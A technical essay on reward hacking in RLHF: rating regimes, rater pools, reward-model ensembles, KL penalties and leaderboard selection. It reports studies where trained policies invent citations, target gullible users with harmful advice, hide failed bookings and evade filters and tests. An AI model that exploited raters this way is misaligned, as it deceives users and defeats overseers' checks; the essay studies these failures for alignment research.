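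In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Sikchi, Hejna and colleagues found that DPO and similar methods get worse at high levels of drift much as standard RLHF does, often before completing one pass through the dataset. DPO therefore still has a surrogate, but it is implicit in the policy. This removes a useful diagnostic, since a developer with a separate reward model can compare its scores with fresh human judgments and see when the two diverge.

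## Fresh ratings during training compared with a fixed dataset

Developers can collect all their ratings before they start training the policy, or they can keep collecting them as the policy changes. With a fixed dataset, raters only compare outputs from the reference policy or some other earlier source, while with fresh ratings they compare outputs from the current policy. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes two methods that differ in how fresh the ratings are. Periodic training, also called iterated RLHF, alternates between collecting ratings and retraining. Online training updates the reward model and the policy after every small batch of ratings, which was 64 comparisons in this paper.

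Training on a fixed dataset of ratings is like sending an image classifier a set of pictures chosen in advance, building a copy from its answers, and attacking the copy without checking the results on the original. Fresh ratings make the attack adaptive, because each query depends on earlier answers, as in the Boundary Attack. The limit on gains from comparisons chosen in advance therefore doesn't apply to fresh ratings.

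Usually the queries change only because the policy changes, and nobody chooses them to fool raters. Some developers do choose queries that will be informative. Asghari's team generated 16 responses to each prompt and requested feedback on the pair on which 100 small reward predictors disagreed most. When the prompt asked about the sentiment of a comment, this method chose a pair that answered "positive" and "neutral" rather than a pair that said "positive" in two different ways.

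Fresh ratings remove exploits that work only on the reward model, because raters see these strange outputs and mark them down, which corrects the reward model. But fresh ratings also reinforce exploits that work on raters. Raters see the newest misleading outputs too, and each mistaken approval raises the score of similar outputs in the next round.

### Two exploits over three rounds

Suppose that 94% of the reference policy's answers are ordinary, 1% end with a meaningless plea for help, and 5% contain an invented citation. Raters prefer an answer with a plea to an ordinary one 12% of the time. They don't check citations, so they prefer an answer with an invented citation to an ordinary one 60% of the time. If ordinary answers have a Bradley–Terry score of 0, answers with a plea score −2 and answers with an invented citation score 0.4.

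The first reward model was trained on few examples of pleas or invented citations. By accident it gives pleas a score of 1, and it gives invented citations only 0.2. Ratings of the round 1 policy change these scores to −2 and 0.3, and ratings of the round 2 policy raise the citation score to 0.4. In each round, the developers restart from the reference policy and apply ideal training with $\beta = 0.2$.

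| | Reference policy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 94% | 37% | 81% | 72% |
| Answers with a plea | 1% | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| Answers with an invented citation | 5% | 5% | 19% | 28% |
| How often raters prefer the policy's answer to an ordinary one | 50% | 28% | 52% | 53% |

A developer with a fixed dataset would be left with the round 1 policy, which is terrible, though any rater could see that. Two more rounds of ratings remove the pleas and raise approval slightly above where it started. By then, invented citations have become more than five times as common, and the developer could not tell this from the approval figures.

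Part of that increase comes from removing the pleas. Even if the first reward model had scored citations correctly, they would have made up only 13% of answers in round 1, because the pleas crowded them out.

Restarting also limits the damage. If the developers instead continued from the round 3 policy and measured drift from the latest policy each time, two more rounds would raise the share of invented citations to 74% and then 96%. But if raters started checking citations, fresh ratings would remove both exploits.

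### Ratings collected only at the start

Christiano and colleagues tested what happens without fresh ratings by collecting every comparison at the beginning of training. They used 700 comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Instead of people, a program chose whichever clip had the higher true score.

In Pong, a table tennis game, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. As the policy's play changed during training, it reached situations that the early comparisons didn't cover, and the reward model captured only part of the true reward there. The researchers concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

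Because the program's answers always matched the true score, the failure must have come from the reward model or the training, not from mistaken raters. For the same reason, the test can't show whether fresh ratings favour exploits that work on people.

### Whether raters can keep up

Fresh ratings help only if they arrive before the policy has done much damage. In March 2023, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argued that a policy might exploit its reward model faster than people could correct it. A critic disagreed, and Adam Gleave, who co-wrote the paper, debated the point online.

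The critic argued that a vulnerable reward model mainly means that developers need more ratings. The reward model only has to be right about the outputs that the current policy produces, and each new round of ratings lets developers train a little further before the next one. The critic accepted that raters must also be hard for the policy to fool but considered that a different problem, although it is the main problem for exploits that work on people.

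Gleave agreed that the policy would at worst keep moving from one exploit to another, which would make it useless but probably not dangerous. He worried that training could require an enormous number of ratings. That number might grow only linearly if the reward model generalises well from each correction, but exponentially if raters have to reject almost every exploit separately. For example, if an exploit can combine any of 20 quirks, a reward model that learns about each quirk separately needs 20 corrections, but one that needs a correction for every combination needs about a million.

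The critic replied that RLHF was already commercially successful and that larger models seemed to need fewer ratings. Gleave thought this might stop being true once developers wanted policies to do things the underlying model couldn't already do, because that would take far more training.

They also disagreed about whether a temporary exploit has lasting effects. Gleave was unsure whether later corrections would remove bad behaviour that training had once rewarded or just make it harder to detect. The critic saw little reason to expect that brief periods of exploiting the reward model would affect how the policy generalised.

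Gleave suggested a way to avoid rewarding such behaviour in the first place:

1. Train the policy against the current reward model.
2. Ask people to rate the resulting outputs, and update the reward model.
3. Roll the policy back to its last saved version, which discards everything it learned in step 1.
4. Train it again with the new reward model, and repeat the process until people approve of the result.

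The discarded run reveals the exploits, and the policy that developers keep is never rewarded for the ones that raters recognise. Gleave expected this to take many more ratings than ordinary RLHF, and proposed using the number of extra ratings to measure how serious the reward model's weaknesses are. But rolling back can't remove an exploit that raters like, because the process ends when they approve of what the policy does.

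Bukharin and colleagues similarly anticipate exploits. They use an adversarial policy to find bad responses and add these to the reward model's training data, which makes ordinary policy training more stable.

### Four rounds of correction

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested several versions of repeated training in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a language model with 410 million parameters over four rounds. In each round, they collected comparisons on 1,000 prompts and trained a new reward model with 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the raters, and its scores counted as the true reward.

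In the first round, the true reward collapsed once the policy had drifted more than about 200 nats from the reference policy, and eventually became negative. In the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high drift with every tested way of combining ratings. The gap between predicted and true reward shrank with each round, but most of the improvement came in the first three, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The average scores also did not show that the distributions of predicted and true rewards moved apart again at high drift.

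Training each reward model on all the ratings collected worked better than using only the latest ones. Restarting from the reference policy, which is close to Gleave's rollback, was the most robust choice. When the researchers continued from the previous policy instead, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered. Its average true reward was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds.

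This supports Gleave's view that early mistakes can last. They lasted here because long training had made the policy's responses less varied, which left later rounds with few alternatives to reinforce. That is a more mundane reason than the policy learning behaviour that escapes notice. The results also give the critic's position some support, since repeated corrections made the reward model much more reliable. The experiment provides no evidence for either side about mistaken raters, because any flaw in the larger reward model counted as part of the true reward.

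### How many ratings online training saves

Recent experiments support the critic's expectation that RLHF would need fewer ratings. Asghari's team trained Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on simulated choices from a much larger reward model, which Google had trained on real human feedback. Online training with informative pairs needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline training with 200,000. The team projects that a million online comparisons would match a billion offline ones, but this extrapolates far beyond the data.

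Updating more often was not enough by itself, since policies trained with earlier online methods improved for a while and then got much worse. The team prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for every response. Updating the policy directly from the comparisons, without a reward model, gave only a modest improvement over offline training.

A theoretical result points the same way. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse DPO with fresh comparisons in each round. Let $\varepsilon$ be the remaining distance from the ideal policy, measured in the policy's parameters. Let $C$ measure how poorly the starting policy covers the kinds of responses that matter under the ideal policy. Leaving out constants, the numbers of comparisons needed are

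$$n_{\text{fixed}}\gtrsim\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{fresh}}\approx C\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

Reducing the distance between the policy and the ideal from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 100 times as many comparisons with a fixed dataset in the worst case, but only twice as many with fresh ones. Each round moves the policy closer to the ideal, so developers can learn more from its next responses about what remains to be learned. This result holds only for a simplified class of policies and large enough batches.

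Kim's team assumes that the comparisons reflect the true reward. If they also reflect raters' mistakes, the policy learns to exploit those mistakes faster too. Asghari's team used the same simulated rater for training and evaluation, so learning to exploit that rater would also have counted as an improvement.

Some methods called "online" or "iterative" don't use fresh human ratings. In iterative DPO, developers often fit a reward model once and use it to label the policy's new responses. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) compared this with ordinary DPO, starting both from the same dataset. Iterative DPO consistently performed better, although its new labels came from a reward model trained on the same data ordinary DPO used.

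Part of the advantage came from having a separate reward model, which judged new responses more accurately than the one implicit in the DPO policy. The team matched iterative DPO without generating new responses by transferring the separate model's predicted preferences into the policy, which cut training time by about 42%. A better benchmark score for an iterative method is therefore weak evidence for the value of new human judgments. When a fixed reward model labels the responses, no person sees the strange outputs, so training lacks the correction that fresh ratings provide.

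*Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) also reports that online and hybrid methods did much better than offline ones on three common benchmarks, but that the quality and variety of the model's own responses often limited them. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) likewise says that rating current outputs exposes errors that old comparisons miss, but can't reinforce good behaviour that the policy rarely produces.

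### When the policy's outputs shape the ratings

Fresh ratings also give the policy more influence over the data used to train it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm and colleagues tested whether repeated rounds of ranking and training would stop the spread of the keyword "AI", which they had trained their model to mention in its better answers. After each round, they took the best-performing policy, sampled four answers to each of 2,560 new prompts and had GPT-4.1 rank them. They added these rankings to the old ones, trained a new reward model and restarted policy training from the initial policy.

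The keyword spread about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. It spread more slowly in the fourth, and the fifth largely suppressed it, even though the evaluator had not begun marking it down. By then, the trained policies mentioned AI in almost every answer, so most new pairs had the keyword in both answers and diluted the pairs from earlier rounds in which only one answer had it. The quality of the answers also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

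Restarting from the initial policy did not stop the keyword from spreading in the early rounds, because that policy's better answers already tended to contain the keyword and the evaluator kept approving them. Keeping all the old ratings worked best for Wolf's team, but it also kept the lopsided pairs in the data.

Better reward models did not solve the problem either. Hahm's team tried four outside reward models that scored answers lower for mentioning AI when the content was otherwise similar. When the team used these models to pick the best of several answers, the keyword still became more common, because the answers that contained it were better. The team also tried three reward models designed to resist exploits. With one, the keyword appeared in 100% of answers. The other two limited it to 59% and 67%, but the policies trained with them beat the initial policy only 64% and 70% of the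 time, compared with over 90% for the first.

The bias could also spread to models that had never linked the keyword to quality. The researchers trained two such models with reward models fitted to the lopsided comparisons. The share of answers that mentioned AI rose from 10% to 21.4% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. In a separate test, they mixed lopsided pairs into an ordinary dataset, fitted a reward model to it, and used that reward model to choose among answers. When lopsided pairs made up 5% of the data, the keyword spread about as much as it had with the original dataset. A developer who trains a new model on old comparisons could therefore pass on an earlier model's habits along with the raters' preferences.

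## Exploiting one rater and exploiting many

More than 6,400 annotators contributed to HelpSteer3. A reward model fitted to ratings from so many people averages their preferences instead of imitating any one annotator. If 70% of annotators like bullet points and 30% hate them, the reward model learns a mild preference for bullet points that no annotator has. An exploit has to work on this average, which seems harder than fooling one person. How much harder depends on whether the annotators share weaknesses and whether the policy can distinguish between them.

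### Attacks on a random target

Some developers protect image classifiers with randomness. They rotate or blur each picture by a random amount before labeling it, so an alteration that works once may fail the next time. Attackers responded by aiming at the average. Anish Athalye and colleagues called their version "expectation over transformation". The attacker looks for a picture $x$ that maximises

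$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[F(t(x))\big]$$

where $t$ is a random transformation and $F$ is the score for the target label. To do this, the attacker draws a batch of transformations, averages their gradients and takes a step. Athalye's team used the method to print a toy turtle that a classifier labeled "rifle" from nearly every angle.

Training on human ratings does the same with raters in place of rotations. Let $F_i(y)$ be the approval that rater $i$ gives to output $y$, and let $\bar F(y)$ be the average over the whole pool. If developers assign raters at random, the training update becomes

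$$\mathbb{E}_{y,i}\big[F_i(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\bar F(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

One randomly chosen rater per output is therefore enough to push the policy, on average, toward what the pool approves. Differences between raters add noise to the search, much as inconsistency within one rater's answers does, but the policy can still learn what the pool approves. These differences do change which exploits survive, because training will select against a trick that delights one rater and irritates the rest.

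### When numbers protect

Developers can also show the same pair to several raters and keep the majority's choice. Suppose that a wrong answer fools each rater with probability $p$, independently of the others. For an odd number of raters $k$, it fools the majority with probability

$$\sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k}\binom{k}{j}\,p^{j}(1-p)^{k-j}$$

| Raters | Majority fooled if $p=40\%$ | Majority fooled if $p=60\%$ |
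|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 32% | 68% |
| 25 | 15% | 85% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

This is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. It is better known for the optimistic case, in which a large panel almost always rejects an exploit that fools 40% of people, but it also implies that the panel almost always accepts one that fools 60%.

Majority labels also make training respond more strongly. A wrong answer that beats the right one in 60% of single judgments leads by 0.41 points on the Bradley–Terry scale. With $\beta$ at 0.2, ideal training then multiplies the wrong answer's odds against the right one by about 7.6. If the labels come from five-person majorities, the lead grows to 0.77 points and the multiplier to about 46. If the wrong answer wins only 40% of single judgments, the right answer's odds grow by these same factors.

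Even an average of 40% may be less reassuring than it looks in the table. Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers fool 70% of raters and the other half fool 10%. The average is still 40%, but a majority vote of five raters accepts 42% of the wrong answers, slightly more than a single rater would. Training will then make the more convincing wrong answers more common, and the majority accepts 84% of those. A developer should therefore worry about how many raters the best available exploit can fool, which an average over ordinary mistakes can badly understate.

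### Weaknesses that raters share

Raters who work under the same time limit, follow the same instructions and can't open the cited sources will tend to make the same mistakes. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one rater's error across outputs, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors of any two raters. The average error of $k$ raters has variance

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\Big(k\sigma^2+k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2\Big)=\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

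Adding raters shrinks the second term but does not change $\rho\sigma^2$. A thousand raters are equivalent to about ten independent ones if $\rho$ is 0.1, and to about three if $\rho$ is 0.3.

The table gives the share of the gain in approval that consists of rater error, calculated with the earlier selection formula. The calculation assumes that one rater's errors vary as much as the outputs' true quality and that training selects outputs by their average approval.

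| Raters | $\rho=0$ | $\rho=0.1$ | $\rho=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 17% | 22% | 31% |
| 25 | 4% | 12% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9% | 23% |

Five raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 do slightly better than a thousand whose errors have a correlation of 0.3. So a developer may gain more from raters with different training, tools or instructions than from a larger number of similar ones.

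Actual values of $\rho$ are hard to come by, because researchers usually report how often raters agree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* puts typical agreement between human annotators at 60–75%. But people can agree because they are both right or because they have made the same mistake. If each rater picks the better response with probability $a$, two raters agree with probability

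$$1-2a(1-a)(1-\rho)$$

Raters who are right 80% of the time and err independently would agree 68% of the time. So would raters who are right 70% of the time and whose errors have a correlation of about 0.24. To tell these cases apart, we have to check which answers were correct.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers can apply the same idea to the reward model, which imitates the raters, by training several reward models and combining their scores. An exploit then has to work on the whole ensemble. If a strange answer had a 40% chance of fooling each of five independent reward models, it would have about a 1% chance of fooling all five.

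The Cambridge and UCL researchers behind *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

$$R=\bar r-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(r_1,\dots,r_5)$$

A larger reward model supplied the labels and served as the true reward, and in some runs the team flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. When they chose the best of up to 12,500 responses, the lowest-score and penalty rules prevented overoptimization. The mean failed with noisy labels, since one reward model's large mistake can raise it. In PPO training, the two cautious rules still needed a small penalty for drift. A single reward model needed one 20 times as large, which made the final policy noticeably worse.

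The flipped labels were random, however, so the experiment did not test ensembles on mistakes that raters make consistently.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data for two of their three tasks and got less favourable results. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models at each size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary data. But when two reward models came from different pretraining runs, their top-scoring response out of 16 differed more than half the time.

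Using different pretraining runs helped. When an ensemble with five different pretraining runs chose the Reddit summaries, a larger reward model scored them higher than the reference policy's summaries 90% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble that shared one pretraining run and 85.3% for an average single model.

But the team also found five changes in the policies' outputs that every member of the ensemble rewarded. The policy trained for helpfulness wrote lists in about half of its answers. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the team trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries got shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the chances of making an error.

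Not all of these habits came from raters. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data, so raters showed no obvious preference for them. They did slightly prefer longer summaries, and training exaggerated that preference. Agreement among reward models is therefore poor evidence that an answer is good. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the policy far from the rated examples, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

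Later work has mostly reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave a single reward model three final layers, each producing its own score, and this countered the decline that appeared under standard PPO. A larger model again served as the true reward. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), another comparison found that ensembles work better when each member has its own small set of adjustments throughout the network than when members differ only in the final layer. This fits the correlation formula, in which ensembles help more when their members make different errors.

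### Disagreement that averaging hides

A 60% preference for an answer could mean that every rater is unsure and leans slightly toward it. It could also mean that the answer fooled 60% of raters while the other 40% spotted a mistake. The reward model gives the answer the same 0.41-point lead in both cases, so the lead doesn't show whether any raters spotted a mistake.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is one example, and the instructions that the rater followed are another. They prove that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, an old voting rule. For a response $a$ in a set of responses $A$,

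$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b\in A}P(a\succ b)$$

which is the average chance that $a$ beats another response. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs.

A response's Borda count depends on how often it wins comparisons, regardless of how much each user gains or loses. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose that mentioning the grant makes 80% of users worse off by 1 point each and 20% better off by 20 points each. The average benefit is 3.2 points per user, but the response that mentions the grant loses 80% of comparisons.

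An exploit can use the same asymmetry by pleasing many people a little while badly misleading a few. If hidden context affected every response in the same way, the ranking would usually still match the average benefit. But in general, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. They also point out that giving extra weight to strong feelings would not be a safe fix, because it could let the people with the most extreme preferences control the outcome. Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie, since someone who wants a response to win can rank its main rival below responses they consider worse.

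Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response. In one version it outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and developers fit it with

$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The researchers tested this on Anthropic's 2022 dataset, in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They didn't tell the reward model which was which. Then they estimated how much of the variation in scores the text itself explained. This share is also the correlation between the scores that two randomly drawn contexts would give to the same response. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined.

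That is the closest thing here to a measured correlation between raters, but it covers all their judgments, including the correct ones. The values also depend heavily on the method. A second version of the reward model gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 for the same data.

The range is useful when raters disagree, but it can't reveal an exploit that fools all of them. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range reduced this to 20.3% in one version and 13.4% in the other, though accuracy at judging helpfulness was about two points lower than the ordinary model's. The test did not involve a policy.

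### A policy that can tell raters apart

Paid annotators are usually anonymous to the policy, so it can only learn tricks that work across the pool. Users reveal more about themselves, because they write the prompts and a chatbot may keep notes on them. Let $w_i$ be the share of raters of type $i$. Then

$$\sum_i w_i\max_y F_i(y)\;\ge\;\max_y\sum_i w_i F_i(y)$$

The left side is the best average approval a policy can get if its answers can depend on which type it faces, and the right side is the best it can get if it has to answer everyone the same way.

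Suppose that encouraging a bad habit raises a gullible user's rating by 3 points and lowers everyone else's by 3, and that 2% of users are gullible. A policy that encouraged the habit in everyone would lower the average rating by 2.88 points. A policy that encouraged it only in gullible users would raise the average by 0.06, because no other user's rating would fall.

Williams and Carroll tested this with simulated users. Each round of training had four steps:

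1. The current policy talked to users whose backgrounds and opening messages Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written.
2. Another language model played the users and rated the policy's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. They trained the policy on these reactions and began the next round with the new version.

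| Setting | What the policy learned |
|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Bookings with a tool that always failed | To claim success or talk the user out of the booking |
| Advice about a risky choice | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | To agree with extreme views |

The initial policy had gone through safety training and rarely behaved badly outside the advice setting, although it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

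The researchers then made only some of the therapy users exploitable. When 2% were exploitable, the policy learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and gave the others appropriate advice. This was fairly easy because the stored notes described exploitable users as people who follow suggestions without question.

In follow-up tests where half the users were exploitable, the policy learned to target them without such an obvious clue. It learned even faster when the only clue was a favourite colour, red for exploitable users and blue for the rest. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the policy more careful. When the two groups started with identical messages and notes, the policy had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with others.

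The rarer exploitable users are, the stronger the clue a policy needs to identify them. If a successful manipulation gains as much reward as a failed one loses, manipulating a user raises expected reward whenever that user is more likely than not to be exploitable. If half of users are exploitable, any clue that a user is one of them is enough, but if only 2% are, the clue must be 49 times as common among them as among everyone else. The 2% experiment supplied a clue about that strong, so it doesn't show that a policy could identify a rare group from weak clues.

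Filtering the training data helped in some settings and backfired in others. GPT-4o-mini removed the conversations it classified as harmful. In the booking setting, this stopped the policy from lying about failed bookings, but the policy learned to discourage people from booking, for instance by mentioning bad weather in New York. The filter often missed this, even though the researchers had given it the tool's errors and told it that hiding them was deceptive. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught the blatant cases, but the policy still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

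Adding ordinary safety data did little to fix the problem, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Standard tests did not reveal it either. After training with 2% exploitable users, the policy scored the same on sycophancy and toxicity as before, probably because the test questions rarely contained the clues that set off the behaviour.

No real users took part in these experiments. A language model predicted what would please a gullible user, and in the advice setting the researchers made harmful choices turn out well. But companies do train on real users' reactions, as OpenAI did for a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025 for excessive flattery. Williams and Carroll note that paid annotators can also give a policy clues about who they are if they write the prompts themselves.

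### Selecting models by public vote

A crowd can also be the target when developers choose among finished models. On Chatbot Arena, anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Bradley–Terry scores and ranks the models publicly.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies tested many private versions of a model and published only the score of the one they released. It counted 27 private models that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. The paper acknowledges that many of its researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

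Choosing the highest of many scores favours lucky ones. If $N$ equally good versions have scores with a standard error of $s$, the highest score will be too high by an average of about $1.5s$ for 10 versions, $2s$ for 27 and $2.2s$ for 50. The Cohere team submitted the same model twice and got scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 20 points, which makes $s$ roughly 10. The highest-scoring of 27 identical models would then score about 20 points too high on average, equivalent to winning 53% of votes against an equally good model.

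*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the organisers at LMArena, estimates a smaller boost of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. It also rejects the paper's simulated gains, given as about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another, because they depend on how much variation the researchers assumed between versions. That criticism seems right, and the two scores for the identical model were within the margin of error, as LMArena also says.

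Selecting the highest-scoring version of a model can find real differences between versions as well as lucky scores. Two versions of another Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. LMArena argues that any substantial boost must come from a better model, and that a benchmark is meant to identify the best version. This assumes that votes measure quality. New votes from the same crowd will expose a lucky score, but they won't remove the lead of a model that exploits a taste or blind spot most voters share.

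Meta's Llama 4 entry on LMArena shows how a company can tune a model to a crowd of raters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a version customised for human preference. LMArena then added the publicly downloadable version to the site.

Private tests also provide data for such tuning. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, since replaced, let companies receive up to 20% of the votes on their unreleased models. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and found that raising the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. LMArena replied that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result is only indirect evidence about human voters.

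The researchers wanted the site to publish every tested score and to limit each company to about three private versions at a time. The site, now called Arena, has done neither. Its April 2026 policy still allows companies to test several versions and receive the results privately. If a model released early on the site differs from the later public version, Arena removes it until it has been retested.

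Other changes deal with luck and known biases. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since September 2025 a privately tested model's score has carried a "preliminary" label until enough new votes arrive after the model's release. That month Arena also began discarding votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. In May 2026 it started counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats, and corrected them for two biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier replies. Arena could correct for these because it records each answer's position and origin, but it has no record of when voters missed a mistake in the answer they chose.

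## Why the limit on drift from the starting model is not a perturbation bound

An attack on an image classifier usually has to keep the altered picture so close to the original that its true label cannot have changed. RLHF also has a limit, the KL penalty for drifting from the reference policy. This penalty measures how much the probabilities of the policy's outputs have changed, so a trained policy can still move from right answers to wrong ones. The penalty is weakest against exploits that the reference policy already uses often.

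### Distance between pictures and distance between distributions

A limit on how much a picture may be changed, such as the earlier limit of $\epsilon$ on the change to any pixel, is called a perturbation bound. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) explains that the bound lets researchers apply the original picture's label to altered versions without looking at them. If someone has labeled the original a cat, every picture within a small enough $\epsilon$ of it is also a cat, and any other answer from the classifier is an error.

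KL divergence depends on the probabilities two policies assign to outputs, not on what the outputs mean. Suppose the reference policy is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra" 80% of the time and "Sydney" 20%. A trained policy that gives each answer half the time has a KL divergence of 0.22 nats from the reference. The divergence would be the same if Sydney were the capital. A harmless change can produce a much larger divergence. If the reference policy writes "It's Canberra" only 1% of the time, a policy that always uses that wording has a divergence of 4.6 nats.

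| | Perturbation bound | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Distance from the original picture | Shift in the probabilities of responses |
| Where it applies | Every altered picture | An average over prompts and responses |
| How strict it is | Fixed maximum, $\epsilon$ | A price, $\beta$, for each nat |
| Effect on correctness | Keeps the true label the same if $\epsilon$ is small | Right answers can become wrong ones |

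RLHF still resembles an attack without a perturbation bound, because most real attackers don't have one either. Gilmer's team looked for a real system that someone would attack only with undetectable changes and found no convincing case. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop the video or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers write their messages from scratch. Gilmer's team also tested a classifier of handwritten digits that nobody had broken within the usual perturbation bound. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle fooled it after a median of six queries.

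"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" sorts attackers by what they are free to submit. Some may make only undetectable changes to an input, and others may change anything except its content. A third group may submit any input that looks genuine, a fourth any input that delivers a payload such as an advertisement, and a fifth anything at all. A policy in RLHF is closest to the third group, whose input only has to look genuine.

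Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Any classifier with a nonzero error rate is vulnerable. The answer "Sydney" is the equivalent in RLHF. The reference policy already gives it, so training only has to make it more common.

### The price of an exploit in nats

Let $p$ be the share of the reference policy's responses that contain an exploit, and $q$ the share after training. The cheapest way to get from $p$ to $q$ is to multiply the probability of every response with the exploit by one factor and that of every other response by another. The drift is then

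$$K=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

If an exploit goes from 1 in 10,000 responses to half of them, that increase contributes $0.5\ln 5000+0.5\ln 0.50005\approx 3.9$ nats of KL divergence from the starting model.

| Share at the start | Nats to reach half of responses | Nats to reach all responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.2 | 13.8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| 1% | 1.6 | 4.6 |
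| 5% | 0.83 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 1.6 |

A limit of 1 nat would keep an exploit that started at one in 10,000 well below 50%, but would let one that started at 5% or 20% reach 50%. In all these cases, the drift needed to reach 50% is small compared with the 250 nats that Stiennon's overtrained summariser had drifted.

The limit is even looser when a policy uses an exploit on only some prompts, because the penalty is averaged over all prompts. Raising the probability of the one-in-10,000 exploit to 100% on 2% of prompts adds only $0.02\times 9.2\approx 0.18$ nats to the average. Williams and Carroll's policies learned to target gullible users who made up the same share, 2%, of all users.

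In practice, developers usually set the penalty weight $\beta$, and the drift follows from it. Under the formula for ideal training, a score lead of $g$ multiplies one output's odds against another by $e^{g/\beta}$, as *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, explains. An exploit that starts as a share $p$ of responses therefore needs a lead of $\beta\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$ to reach half of them. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an exploit that starts at 20% needs a lead of 0.14 points, which corresponds to winning 53% of comparisons. One that starts at 1 in 10,000 needs 0.92 points, or 72% of comparisons. A common habit can therefore spread if raters prefer it only slightly, while a rare trick has to be clearly more persuasive than an ordinary answer.

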